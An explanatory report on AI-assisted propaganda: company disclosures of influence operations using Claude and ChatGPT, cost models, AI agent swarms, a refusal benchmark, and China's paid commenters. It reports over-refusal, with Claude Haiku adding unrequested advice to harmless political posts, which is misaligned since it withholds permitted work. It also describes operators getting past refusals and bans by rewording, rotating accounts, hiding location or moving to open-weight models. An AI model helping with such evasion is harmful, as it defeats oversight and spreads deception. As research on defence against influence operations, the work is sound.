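The operation GTG-54002 shows how little producing text can achieve by itself. Anthropic traced it to a French advertising agency that appeared to slant political stories for whoever was paying. The agency had Claude, Anthropic's model, write or rewrite articles for fake newspapers in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different countries. Each newspaper had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles, but almost nobody else did.

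Employees and contractors of Russian state media got a very different result from the same model. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-24015, four people used Claude to turn raw material into finished copy for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, and some of it was broadcast. These users did not have to build an audience, though one Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had only about 2,000 views. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state radio and television carried the material.

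In the Fish Food case, Rybar, whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, appears to have supplied text to accounts with no declared link to it. One prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

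Six posts can support only part of that conclusion. A model wrote all of them, so AI authorship cannot explain why one did so much better than another. But there was no human-written post for comparison, so the case cannot show whether AI text does better or worse than a person's. The posts also differed in wording, and the accounts may have differed in more than size. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, so follower count alone does not account for the gap. View counts can also be manipulated. In a Malaysian case, Anthropic found a commercial platform with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. The Fish Food comparison is best read as an example of one prompt producing both a widely seen post and one that almost nobody saw.

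Trolling Stone and No Bell got further than their social media figures suggest, because real news sites published their articles. Many of the No Bell articles were credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed political scientist, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. Writing may have been an obstacle that AI helped to remove here, since an editor is more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one. OpenAI could not establish how the Argentine articles were submitted, and it gives no readership figures for either case. Both operations rank above Fish Food on the Breakout Scale, even though Rybar's own audience is far larger, because the scale is based on spread into new kinds of outlet rather than number of readers.

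The Burke Institute case shows that propaganda operations still copy text even when they use AI. The operators built a website that listed well-known scholars and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong author. One article about migration was credited to an Australian food scientist. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for the posts advertising the site.

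### What the companies cannot see

These reports are a poor guide to how often AI-assisted propaganda succeeds. A company sees only the operations it detects on its own models, and it chooses which of those to publish. Anthropic says it picked notable and novel cases. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines never appear in them.

The companies also tend to see operations early. Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign and write its material, but once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and other companies' data to follow it. It banned several operations, including GTG-54002, before they had time to find an audience, so their low reach may partly reflect the quick bans. Both companies have an interest in reporting that they stopped a threat in time.

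OpenAI also had a stake in the June cases, because one campaign blamed AI data centers for higher household electricity bills and accounts linked to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI acknowledges that the first campaign used an existing public concern and linked to genuine news reports. Its finding of little or no engagement is more credible because it makes OpenAI's own discovery look less important.

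### What production costs now

The break-even rule from Musser's 2023 model, *α* greater than 1/*p*, leaves out the fee for using the model. With the fee included, the cost of each usable post is

cost = (*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p*,

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *c* the model's fee per draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. Writing by hand costs *w*/*L*, about $0.44 a post. If reviewing is four times as fast, three drafts in four are usable and the fee is one cent, the cost falls to (0.11 + 0.01)/0.75, or 16 cents. Over 10 million posts that saves $2.8 million. Musser's simulations put the saving at upwards of $3 million for a model at least that reliable. Campaigns of that size are realistic: data that Twitter released up to 2021 imply about 17 million posts each from operations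 linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia.

Model prices have fallen since 2023, but this matters very little to an operator who keeps a reviewer. If the model fee in the example dropped to zero, the cost per post would fall only from 16 cents to just under 15, because nearly all of it is the reviewer's wages. Better models help more, by raising the share of usable drafts or by letting the operator do without the reviewer.

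Some operators seem to have taken that second step. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used one program to generate invented news in fixed batches and another to schedule the resulting videos, with minimal human oversight. Without a reviewer, the model fee is the only cost of writing. Musser's highest price in 2023 was $0.00006 per token (a word or part of one). At that price, a 1,000-token article would cost six cents to generate, and GTG-54002's 8,913 articles would cost about $535 at that length. With a model that was already 30 times cheaper in 2023, they would cost about $18.

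Distribution and organization cost far more than generating text. One Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to work on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large events. The most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, which would pay for 60 million posts at one cent each.

### Taiwan and India

The companies' records show what operators typed, but seldom why they wanted the output. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials who work against manipulation. In India they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and others who make political content.

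Most interviewees had expected deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings of candidates, but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their AI images obviously artificial because they feared prosecution or damage to their reputations, and they thought a cartoon made its point just as well. In Taiwan the main worry was flooding and distraction more than persuasion, through an effort to promote some stories and distract people from others. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called this "crowding out" and compared it to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic.

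AI helped propaganda operations by making posts harder to recognize as copies and by letting small teams work in more languages. Taiwanese investigators used to spot mainland Chinese operations by their mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, and language models make fewer of these mistakes. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT's captions were varied enough to keep people from noticing that a trending hashtag was paid for. AI replaced the writers, but the operators still hired people to do the posting because labor was cheap.

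Varied wording may also make false consensus more convincing. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that people tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before. Campaigns have long exploited this by having many accounts paste the same message. According to Daepp and colleagues, the experiments found that people were significantly more likely to take AI-varied messages as a sign of real agreement than identical ones. This finding is about how popular an opinion seems, and doesn't establish that readers changed their own.

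Daepp and colleagues disagree with researchers who see distribution as a firm limit on AI propaganda. A well-funded campaign can hire influencers, pay content farms for posts or buy pages that already have followers. This is a fair objection, but operators could already buy an audience before AI, and doing so still takes money, so reach remains a bottleneck. The study also did not measure output or effect. The interviewees were mostly experts, and in Taiwan the researchers did not speak to anyone who made the content.

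### Swarms of AI agents

Operators in all these cases used AI to produce text that people or simple programs then posted. In *Science* in 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that coordinated AI agents could go further and simulate public opinion. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which Schroeder co-wrote, defines an AI swarm as a persistent group of coordinated agents that adapts to feedback and disguises its campaign as ordinary social life. Each agent would keep a stable identity for months and talk to real people in its own voice. Older bots were too repetitive to do this, and human operators were too expensive.

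There is reasonable evidence that the components work. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave eight political personas to four small models that could run on consumer hardware, and had them reply to 180 discussions taken from Reddit. The choice of persona affected the 11,520 replies more than the choice of model did, and replies to a counter-argument were more partisan and more often extreme. One of the same four models did all the scoring, with no human judges, so the results show that a machine could recognize the personas, but not that the replies would convince a person or pass as human for months.

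Anthropic's report describes an early operation that resembles a swarm. A network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Anthropic saw operators clone an activist's account to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. The agent was using trust that a real person had already earned, which is different from getting people to care what a hundred invented strangers think. The Malaysian platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts, and Anthropic found no sign that its material had spread into real communities. But the platform is a weak test of the swarm idea, because much of its work was inflating engagement figures and there was no sign that its accounts could hold long conversations.

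Nobody has measured a swarm's effect on real opinion. Olejnik described an earlier version of Schroeder's argument as a conceptual model of the risk, without measurements. *IO Factory* simulated two campaigns on an imitation social network of 10,000 AI-driven "civilians". Each campaign was run 13 times with 1,000 coordinated operators and compared with 13 matching runs without them. With the operators present, trust in Russia rose by 0.13 points more in one campaign, on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more in the other. About half the civilians interacted with an operator.

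These shifts are small considering that there was one operator for every ten civilians. They also depend on the researchers' own assumptions. Each time a civilian saw a post, the program calculated the change in opinion by multiplying several factors, including how persuasive another AI model judged the post to be, how much the civilian trusted the source and how often the civilian had seen it before. The simulation cannot test whether persuasive posts from trusted sources change minds, because that assumption is built into the formula. Olejnik and colleagues say the results are not estimates of real persuasion. They present the simulation as a way to rehearse defenses, particularly against campaigns in which no single post or account looks suspicious.

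### Account bans and refusals

AI companies have two direct defenses. They can train a model to refuse a request, and they can ban the customer who made it.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, using four kinds of request. A response counted as compliant if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied 44.5% of the time. Ministral 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, complied 91% of the time and often added invented details.

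Some of the caution extended to harmless requests. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, Haiku complied only 70% of the time by the same measure, mostly because it added unrequested advice. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 95% of the time. Refusals can also serve a government's interests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, wrote 96% of the harmless posts but only 18% of those making well-documented criticisms of China.

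An operator can choose among all these models, so the most compliant one sets the level of protection. Stricter refusals at one company mainly protect that company's product from misuse, though they do prevent some specific harms. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, an operator whose requests Claude refused negotiated milder wording and carried on. ChatGPT refused to help plan a Chinese campaign against the politician who is now Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

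When a platform bans an account, the operator has to spend time opening a new one. Musser assumed this takes a worker half an hour to two hours, at an average cost of $6.84. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and replacing all of them at that price would have cost about $200.

Frequent bans could still make a company's model more expensive than writing by hand. Musser found that this happens when somewhere between 1% and 10% of drafts lead to a ban. An open-weight alternative lowers that threshold a great deal. Suppose the company's model produces usable drafts at a rate *p*₁ and the open one at a lower rate *p*₂. The operator keeps using the company's model only while

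*λP* < (*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂,

where *λ* is the chance that a draft leads to a ban and *P* is the cost of replacing the account. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, each draft costs about 9.8 cents. If the open model is 90% as reliable, the right-hand side is about 1.1 cents, and the operator should switch once more than one draft in about 630 leads to a ban. In Musser's simulations, with two fairly reliable models and this gap between them, even ideal detection added less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Without an open alternative it could add up to about $3.5 million. The closer open models come to commercial ones, the less a ban can cost.

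Some propaganda operators kept using AI companies' hosted models, evidently because convenience or quality outweighed the risk of relying on another company. Staff of Russian state media and Iranian state institutions were still using Claude in 2026, and the Iranians had to disguise their location to do so. OpenAI remarked on the irony of Chinese operators using American AI to criticize American AI. Operators with technical skill had reasons to run their own models instead. Indian technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they got around safeguards that way, and Olejnik argued in 2025 that covert operations could not safely depend on another company's servers.

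As long as propaganda operators keep using commercial models, AI companies can learn things about them that nobody else can. OpenAI started with a few AI-written posts and uncovered the Burke Institute and its linked Telegram channels. Anthropic found a technical identifier that tied about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account, and shared it so that others could act on it. Such information is probably worth more than the few dollars that a ban costs the operator, and the companies lose access to it if the operator moves to a private model. Stricter monitoring might therefore drive away the most capable operators first. Requiring customers to identify themselves has a similar drawback, though it can deter casual misuse. Indian fact-checkers saw use of a voice-cloning service drop when it introduced a $1 monthly fee, because payment tied each user to a name.

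Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting campaigns, for instance by looking for accounts whose opinions and tone are unnaturally consistent. Coordinated operations leave traces whichever model writes their text. The fake newspapers in GTG-54002 published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, and most of the accounts promoting them were created in the same two months. The platforms that carry the posts are best placed to notice these traces. OpenAI's models had not written the posts that spread the false story about ChatGPT data, and X appears to have suspended the accounts behind them without OpenAI's help.

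## China's paid government commenters and the leaked Zhanggong emails

Chinese officials were posting under false identities on a huge scale before language models could write the posts. Chinese internet users call these commenters the "50c party", after a rumor that the state pays them five jiao (about eight US cents) per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analyzed the first large collection of posts that certainly came from these commenters. Most of the posts were cheerful and patriotic, and they contained almost no argument, so the researchers concluded that the government wanted to change the subject. Until then, most journalists and academics had believed that the commenters' job was to argue with the government's critics.

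Ordinary users were poor at spotting the commenters. The researchers sampled 128 posts by people accused of belonging to the 50c party, and about two-thirds of the posts argued about politics or taunted foreign countries. The accused people whom the researchers could identify included a former chief economist of the World Bank and a comedian, neither of whom was likely to be a government commenter.

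### What the emails contained

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in the southeastern province of Jiangxi. Many came from staff elsewhere in the local government, who sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for finishing an assignment. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from 1,208 of these emails.

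More than 200 government offices, including the sports bureau, the tax bureau and the district court, wrote 99.3% of the posts. The researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid per post, and guessed that commenting was part of the job or counted in performance reviews. They looked for bots and found none. Among the posts whose site was recorded in the emails, slightly more than half were comments on government websites. The rest were on commercial platforms, mainly Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter.

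King and colleagues sorted posts into five categories:

1. Cheerleading, such as "I love China" or a tribute to revolutionary martyrs.
2. Praise or suggestions that nobody would dispute, such as thanks for a housing program.
3. Factual reports, such as news of free motorway travel over a holiday.
4. Argument, meaning praise or criticism that takes a side on a disputed question.
5. Taunting of foreign countries or of people who admire them.

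The researchers categorized 200 randomly chosen leaked posts by hand and found none in the last two categories. If even 5% of all the posts had belonged there, the chance of drawing none would have been less than 1 in 25,000. They then used a statistical program to estimate each category's share of the whole collection.

| Posts | Cheerleading | Undisputed praise | Factual reports | Argument | Taunting |
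|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused of being 50c | 5% | 22% | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| In the leaked emails | 80% | 14% | Few | Almost none | Almost none |
| By Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% | Almost none |
| By other suspected accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | Almost none | 4% |
| By suspected accounts in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

Commenters might have argued with critics but reported only their cheerful posts to the office. To check this, King and colleagues downloaded every post they could find from the 498 Weibo accounts in the archive, 167,977 in all, and found that argument was still rare (third row).

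### Finding commenters outside the archive

The last two rows required a way to recognize commenters without leaked emails. The researchers looked for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo page and had ten or fewer followers. Of the 498 known accounts, 202 met both conditions. These "exclusive" accounts posted almost only government material and advertisements. The other 296 seemed to be the real accounts of government employees, who mixed assigned posts with news of their children and favorite teams. Since both kinds rarely argued, the researchers judged that they could study exclusive accounts alone. They found 829 more exclusive accounts in Zhanggong, then applied the same conditions in a random sample of 100 counties.

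To check these guesses, they sent private messages on Weibo while posing as ordinary users. The message praised something the person had written and asked whether they had any experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting, the government's terms for the work. Among the suspected commenters who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known commenters from the archive and 19% of a random sample of other users. Because the suspected commenters said yes about as often as the known ones, King and colleagues inferred that practically all the suspected accounts belonged to government commenters.

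That result is encouraging, but the comparison group made the test too easy. The random sample excluded people who engaged with government pages and people with ten or fewer followers. It therefore left out the ordinary citizens most likely to be mistaken for paid commenters, those with very few followers who comment on a county's page. They might well answer yes to a question about online commenting. Only 6.5% of those contacted replied, though the researchers found few differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

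### From one district to 448 million posts

The national estimate multiplies the Zhanggong figures in four steps:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. They covered 202 of the 1,031 exclusive accounts found in Zhanggong, so the researchers multiplied by 1,031/202 and got 154,216 posts.
2. They assumed that 62% of the district's residents used the internet, the national rate for cities. That gives 0.531 posts per internet user.
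3. They applied this rate to Jiangxi province, using national urban and rural rates of internet use, and got 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided this by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi, which gives 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplied by China's 617.58 million users to reach 448 million.

Steps 3 and 4 use different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi. The national rates in step 3 imply about 20 million, but step 4 uses 14.68 million, which raises the rate per user by more than a third. Applying the Zhanggong rate of 0.531 posts per user directly to the whole country gives about 328 million posts. The published figure still holds if national rates overstate internet use in Zhanggong as much as they do in Jiangxi as a whole, but the article does not establish that.

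The estimate is also sensitive to errors in step 1. Exclusive accounts wrote only 689 of the leaked posts, or 1.6%, but the count of these accounts multiplies the total by five. If half of the 829 additional accounts belonged to ordinary people, the published method would give about 268 million posts a year. The calculation also extrapolates from Zhanggong to the rest of China, but Zhanggong was part of the Communist Party's first base area and may emphasize revolutionary martyrs more than other places do. A cautious estimate is that the program produced hundreds of millions of posts a year.

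King and colleagues estimate that about 212 million of the 448 million posts went to commercial platforms, among some 80 billion posts a year. They describe this as 1 in every 178, but that ratio matches the full 448 million, and 212 million is about 1 in 380. Government posts made up a much larger share on some sites. *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata* (Miller, 2016) estimates that government commenters wrote about 15% of the comments on 19 popular Chinese news sites.

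### Why the authors inferred distraction

The emails contain the commenters' posts but seldom the reasons for them. King and colleagues inferred the motive partly from the lack of replies to critics, since people hired to defend the government would presumably have answered them. They also relied on timing, as about 35,000 of the 43,757 posts fell into eight bursts, several of them close to events that could bring crowds onto the streets.

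The clearest case followed deadly riots in Shanshan, in the northwestern region of Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013. At 5:30 p.m. the Zhanggong office circulated an email that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the riots a terrorist incident. By 8:00 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst of about 3,500 posts came just after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The emails also included instructions to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events."

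Distraction makes sense as a tactic because commenters who defend a policy give its critics something to answer and prolong discussion of it. Commenters can avoid this by praising war heroes instead.

This also fits the same researchers' work on censorship from 2013 and 2014, which found that Chinese censors let through a great deal of criticism of leaders and policies but stopped discussions that could produce collective action, such as a crowd gathering in person. Complaints help the central government judge its local officials, and they add little danger because people who live under leaders they didn't elect already know that others have grievances. A government could fall, however, if people learned that others were about to act. On this theory, censors remove talk of gatherings and commenters lead people away from it, while both leave ordinary complaints alone.

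Margaret Roberts, the third author, fitted the commenters into a wider account of censorship in her book *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes three methods:

- Fear means punishing people for what they say.
- Friction means making information slower or harder to find, for example by blocking a website or rearranging search results.
- Flooding means overwhelming social media with posts that distract from current events.

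In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts explains that threats work on journalists and activists, who are few, but lose credibility when anyone with a phone can publish. Open censorship can also backfire because it shows people that there is something to hide. When the government blocked Instagram, many people got around the national firewall for the first time. Friction and flooding avoid this because they rely on users' impatience and most users don't notice them. According to ChinaFile's *Censored*, the main finding of Roberts's book is that even easily evaded censorship can be very effective.

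Roberts's "flooding" covers both burying a message and drawing attention away from it. One in 380 posts is too few to bury much across a whole platform, so the Zhanggong program looks more like distraction, except perhaps in comment sections. News coverage can also distract. In August 2014, within hours of an earthquake in Yunnan province, stories about an internet celebrity's apparent confession to gambling and prostitution filled the Chinese media. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* recounts that the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore the scandal.

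### How well the inference holds

Most of the bursts can be explained as routine propaganda for scheduled events. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs during the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honor the dead. A propaganda office would do this even if nobody had ever protested at Qingming, although King and colleagues point out that the festival has been a focal point for protest and that officials receive warnings about it. The same explanation fits the bursts around a party meeting and a new Martyrs' Day. Only the Shanshan and Urumqi bursts followed unexpected unrest, and together they make up about a tenth of the leaked posts.

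The researchers also labeled the bursts after seeing them. They did not list every riot and protest of those two years and count how many were not followed by a burst, so coincidence is hard to rule out. The Shanshan emails are much stronger evidence than the overall pattern, because they show a single office responding within hours with posts on unrelated topics.

Bureaucratic habit is a serious alternative explanation. Staff who had to report their posts to a superior had good reason to write something safe and quick, such as "I love China." Comments on government websites would satisfy a superior, but it is harder to see how they would distract anyone planning a protest. King and colleagues reply that cheerleading departs from the propaganda department's traditional work of guiding media content, and that habit doesn't explain the timing of the posts. Their reply is persuasive for the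 posts that followed the Shanshan riots but weak for those around holidays.

Paid comments may also create a false impression of consensus. In Russia, according to Re: Russia's *Mistrust Makers*, bots and trolls are most active where users are already strongly pro-Kremlin, and they help the government by demoralizing its opponents, who come to overestimate how many people disagree with them. King and colleagues argue that posts about unrelated subjects cannot change the balance of opinion on a disputed issue. They are right about any single issue, but a page full of grateful posts could still make a discontented reader feel alone.

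Some supporters of the Chinese government do argue online. Unpaid nationalists attack its critics, which may be why the public expected paid commenters to do the same. King and colleagues also allow that the police and the Communist Youth League may run their own programs. Abroad, a network of fake Twitter accounts praised China's health workers during the COVID-19 outbreak, but it also disputed "rumors" about Wuhan and disparaged an exiled dissident, according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Astroturfing*. Argument may be more useful on Twitter because the government cannot delete posts there. State media inside China don't always change the subject either. *We Hear You*, a 2022 study of Weibo, found that they let the public set the agenda and engaged with already popular topics. The evidence for a strategy of avoiding argument covers local officials writing for a domestic audience in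 2013 and 2014.

The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded to an early draft of the study with a Chinese-language editorial. It defended "public opinion guidance" as necessary and said that social media had left the government "no choice". It summarized the findings and disputed them only by implying that the researchers had mixed in posts by unauthorized groups. King and colleagues treat this as tacit confirmation. The editorial supports the claims that the program exists and that the government wants to stop issues from going viral, but its writer would have had no obvious way to check the figure of 448 million.

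### Whether readers were distracted

King and colleagues say they could not measure how distracting the Zhanggong posts were. No other study has measured this, but two have examined closely related questions.

In *Attraction or Distraction?* (2021), Wong and Liang surveyed Chinese internet users in 2018 and again in 2021. Participants read news about a series of government policies, and after each item 523 people in the first survey and 652 in the second could choose to read pro-government comments, critical comments or none. People who started with the pro-government comments tended to switch to the critical ones. In 2021 they also randomly assigned another 601 people to see no comments. The people who could read comments approved of the policies less than those who saw none, although the gap shrank over the course of the survey.

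This is discouraging for a government that hopes to persuade. The experiment provides little evidence about distraction, though, because the pro-government comments were all about the policy. Wong and Liang compared having a choice of comments with having none, so their results don't isolate the effect of pro-government comments.

The best evidence on distraction comes from Russia. In a doctoral dissertation, Anton Sobolev studied several hundred suspected paid supporters of the government who posted on the blogging platform LiveJournal in late 2014 and early 2015, according to Russia Matters' *How Pro-Government “Trolls” Influence Online Conversations in Russia* (2020). Because online discussions drift anyway, Sobolev estimated how a conversation would normally develop and compared that with what happened after a troll stepped in. The trolls moved discussions away from political topics but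 failed to promote the government's agenda. These results cover only people who wrote in the threads, and silent readers may have reacted differently.

### Russian bots and Venezuelan politicians

Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022), in *Why Botter*, tested timing more rigorously than the Zhanggong study could. They identified 1,516 pro-government Russian bots (accounts run by software) in 32 million tweets about Russian politics from 2015 to 2018. They compared the bots' behavior on days with a street protest of at least 1,000 people, on 24 days when opposition accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual, and on randomly chosen ordinary days.

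When the opposition was unusually active online, each bot posted about one extra tweet, and around half of the extra tweets mentioned Vladimir Putin. On protest days, each bot posted only about a quarter of a tweet more, and the bots mentioned Putin less than usual. On both kinds of day they retweeted a wider range of accounts, which is what an operator would do to fill people's feeds with other news. They barely increased their attacks on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

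The bots therefore behaved much like the Zhanggong commenters, posting more and arguing little, but they responded more to opposition posts than to crowds. They added about 1,500 tweets on a day of heavy opposition activity. This is a lower bound because the software was designed to avoid mistaking people for bots, so it missed the more sophisticated bots. Stukal and colleagues don't know who ran the bots. Businesspeople and local politicians may have paid for some of them to show loyalty, much as Zhanggong's clerks reported their posts to their superiors.

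Governments can also distract people without fake accounts. *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (Munger, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) studied Venezuela in early 2014, when protesters blocked parts of Caracas for almost three months to force out President Nicolás Maduro. The government could not censor Twitter, which an American company controlled. The study analyzed more than 100,000 tweets by members of the National Assembly, 121 of whom had active accounts, and used a statistical model to estimate how many topics each side covered per day.

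Opposition members focused on the protests and their demands, while Maduro's allies spread their tweets over many topics and promoted their own hashtags. Munger and colleagues argue that the government could not credibly deny high crime and inflation, which people saw for themselves, but could make the protests look like one subject among many. These politicians posted under their own names, so their tweets were not an influence operation. As in the Zhanggong study, the evidence covers what they posted, not whether Venezuelans gave the protests less attention.

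### Defending against posts that contain nothing false

Fact-checkers can do very little about the Zhanggong posts. "I love China" is not a factual claim, and the motorway really was free over the holiday. The deception was that officials posed as ordinary citizens. A platform can act against this kind of impersonation without judging the content. *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent* (Morales, 2019) describes how, in October 2013, Twitter closed thousands of accounts automated to retweet Maduro.

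According to the leaked records, Zhanggong's commenters normally opened about eight accounts a month, but they opened 156 in February 2014, when Xi told officials to improve their guidance of online opinion. A platform could detect sudden batches of new accounts with hardly any followers, all active around the same event, whatever the posts said. Miller's method similarly ignores a comment's text and uses the traces that commenters' working routines leave in its metadata. It correctly identified up to 94.1% of posts in a leaked set.

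That figure measures how many government posts the method catches, but not how many genuine ones it flags by mistake, and those mistakes matter more as fake posts become rarer. If a detector caught 94% of fake comments and wrongly flagged 6% of real ones, about one flagged comment in four would be genuine where 15% of comments are fake, as on Miller's news sites. Where 1 in 380 is fake, it would flag about 24 genuine comments for every fake one it caught. Platforms should therefore look for groups of accounts that act together in the hours around an event before they judge any single post.

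Timing isn't proof either, because millions of people sincerely honor the dead at Qingming. It is stronger evidence when the posts have no clear connection to the event, such as when new accounts in Jiangxi praise the local economy within hours of a riot in Xinjiang. A language model could help an operator hide a burst of posts by keeping every account chatting all year, but the distracting posts would still have to appear while people were talking about the event.

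Detection doesn't protect people inside China, where the platforms answer to the government that runs the commenters. It is more useful on foreign platforms, where Chinese-language spam has also buried search results during protests. It doesn't help against politicians like Maduro's allies, who act openly. Editors and readers can respond to them only by keeping their attention on the original subject.

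## Spam in search results during Chinese protests

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many blamed China's Covid restrictions for blocking escape and rescue, and within days crowds were protesting in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and other cities. China blocks Twitter, renamed X in 2023, but people there can reach it through a VPN, which routes their traffic through a server abroad. Twitter was one of the few large platforms where they could look for uncensored news, but those who searched for a city's name in Chinese mostly found advertisements for escorts, pornography and gambling.

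The spam during the protests was a case of flooding. It did not involve language models, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. People still dispute whether the Chinese government was involved.

### How much spam there was

The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) describes Chinese-language accounts, some of them silent for months or years, that began posting escort links next to city names early on Sunday 27 November. For hours, people searching for those cities got page after page of useless posts. According to Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*, one analyst found that suspected spam accounts at one point made up over 95% of the results for "Beijing" in Chinese in the "Latest" tab, which lists the newest posts first.

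That estimate covers only one city, in one search tab, at one moment. An American government contractor told the Washington Post that the results were half pornography and half protests, with only pornography after three or four screens. By late Sunday, searches were showing news and pictures of the protests again.

NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* reports that over 3,500 accounts posted more than 72 times a day, a common threshold for suspecting automation, and mentioned China's three largest cities at least once a day between 21 and 30 November. The number of such accounts peaked on 28 November and fell back to its earlier level in December.

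In the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, David Thiel argues that much of the apparent surge in spam was an illusion. Twitter took days to remove spam, so searches always found more of it from recent days than from earlier ones. Suppose spammers post 10,000 advertisements every day and the platform removes 30% of the remaining ones each day. A search today would find all 10,000 from today, 7,000 from yesterday and about 800 from a week ago. Spam would seem to have risen twelvefold in a week, even though spammers posted the same amount every day.

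Thiel tested this by repeating a search for the names of 39 Chinese cities. The search on 29 November found a peak of about 70,000 posts on the 28th. When the team searched again on 8 December, that peak had shrunk by almost half. A search on 4 December found even more posts in the days just before it, though the protests had largely ended. Another search, going back to 15 November, showed that city spam was common well before the fire and had dipped slightly just before the protests.

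These results undermine the claim that spam rose sharply when the protests began, though the peak and decline NPR found suggest that some of the increase in very active accounts may have been real. They don't undermine the 95% estimate, which describes what someone searching for news on 27 November saw, before Twitter cleaned up the results. Thiel accepts that the spam drowned out news of the protests.

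### Who sent it

The case for a government operation was at first based on timing and the revived accounts. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, cited an outside researcher's self-described "quick and dirty analysis" and said it pointed to an intentional attack, according to ABC17 News. The same report included the argument that private individuals were unlikely to be behind sex advertisements, because pornography was among the first things China censored online. But the ban could equally be a reason to advertise on a foreign platform.

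A former Twitter employee told the Washington Post that suspected government-linked accounts had used escort advertisements before, but to discredit one person or a small group by naming them in the text. Kenton Thibaut of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested to NPR that operators might have prepared the accounts in case of unrest around the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. Most accounts in the largest group of escort advertisers dated from September and October of that year.

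Others thought the advertisements were ordinary commercial spam. Matsakis (2022), in *Twitter's Chinese “sex bots” may just be sex bots*, found the same kind of spam in searches for the Chinese names of Berlin and London, where nobody was protesting against lockdowns. Semafor, the news site where Matsakis worked, wrote to a Telegram address that many of the accounts listed, and someone promptly replied to ask where in Beijing the client was. By the end of the week, Stamos thought Twitter's defenses against non-English spam might be collapsing.

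The search terms that the spam targeted are also evidence against government censorship. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University told NPR that the government would more likely have flooded mentions of the places where people were protesting, and that its known operations usually push a political message. Thiel expected a censor to target protest slogans. Only 48,603 tweets used the common slogans between 22 November and 1 December, so burying them would have taken far less effort than burying search results for 39 cities.

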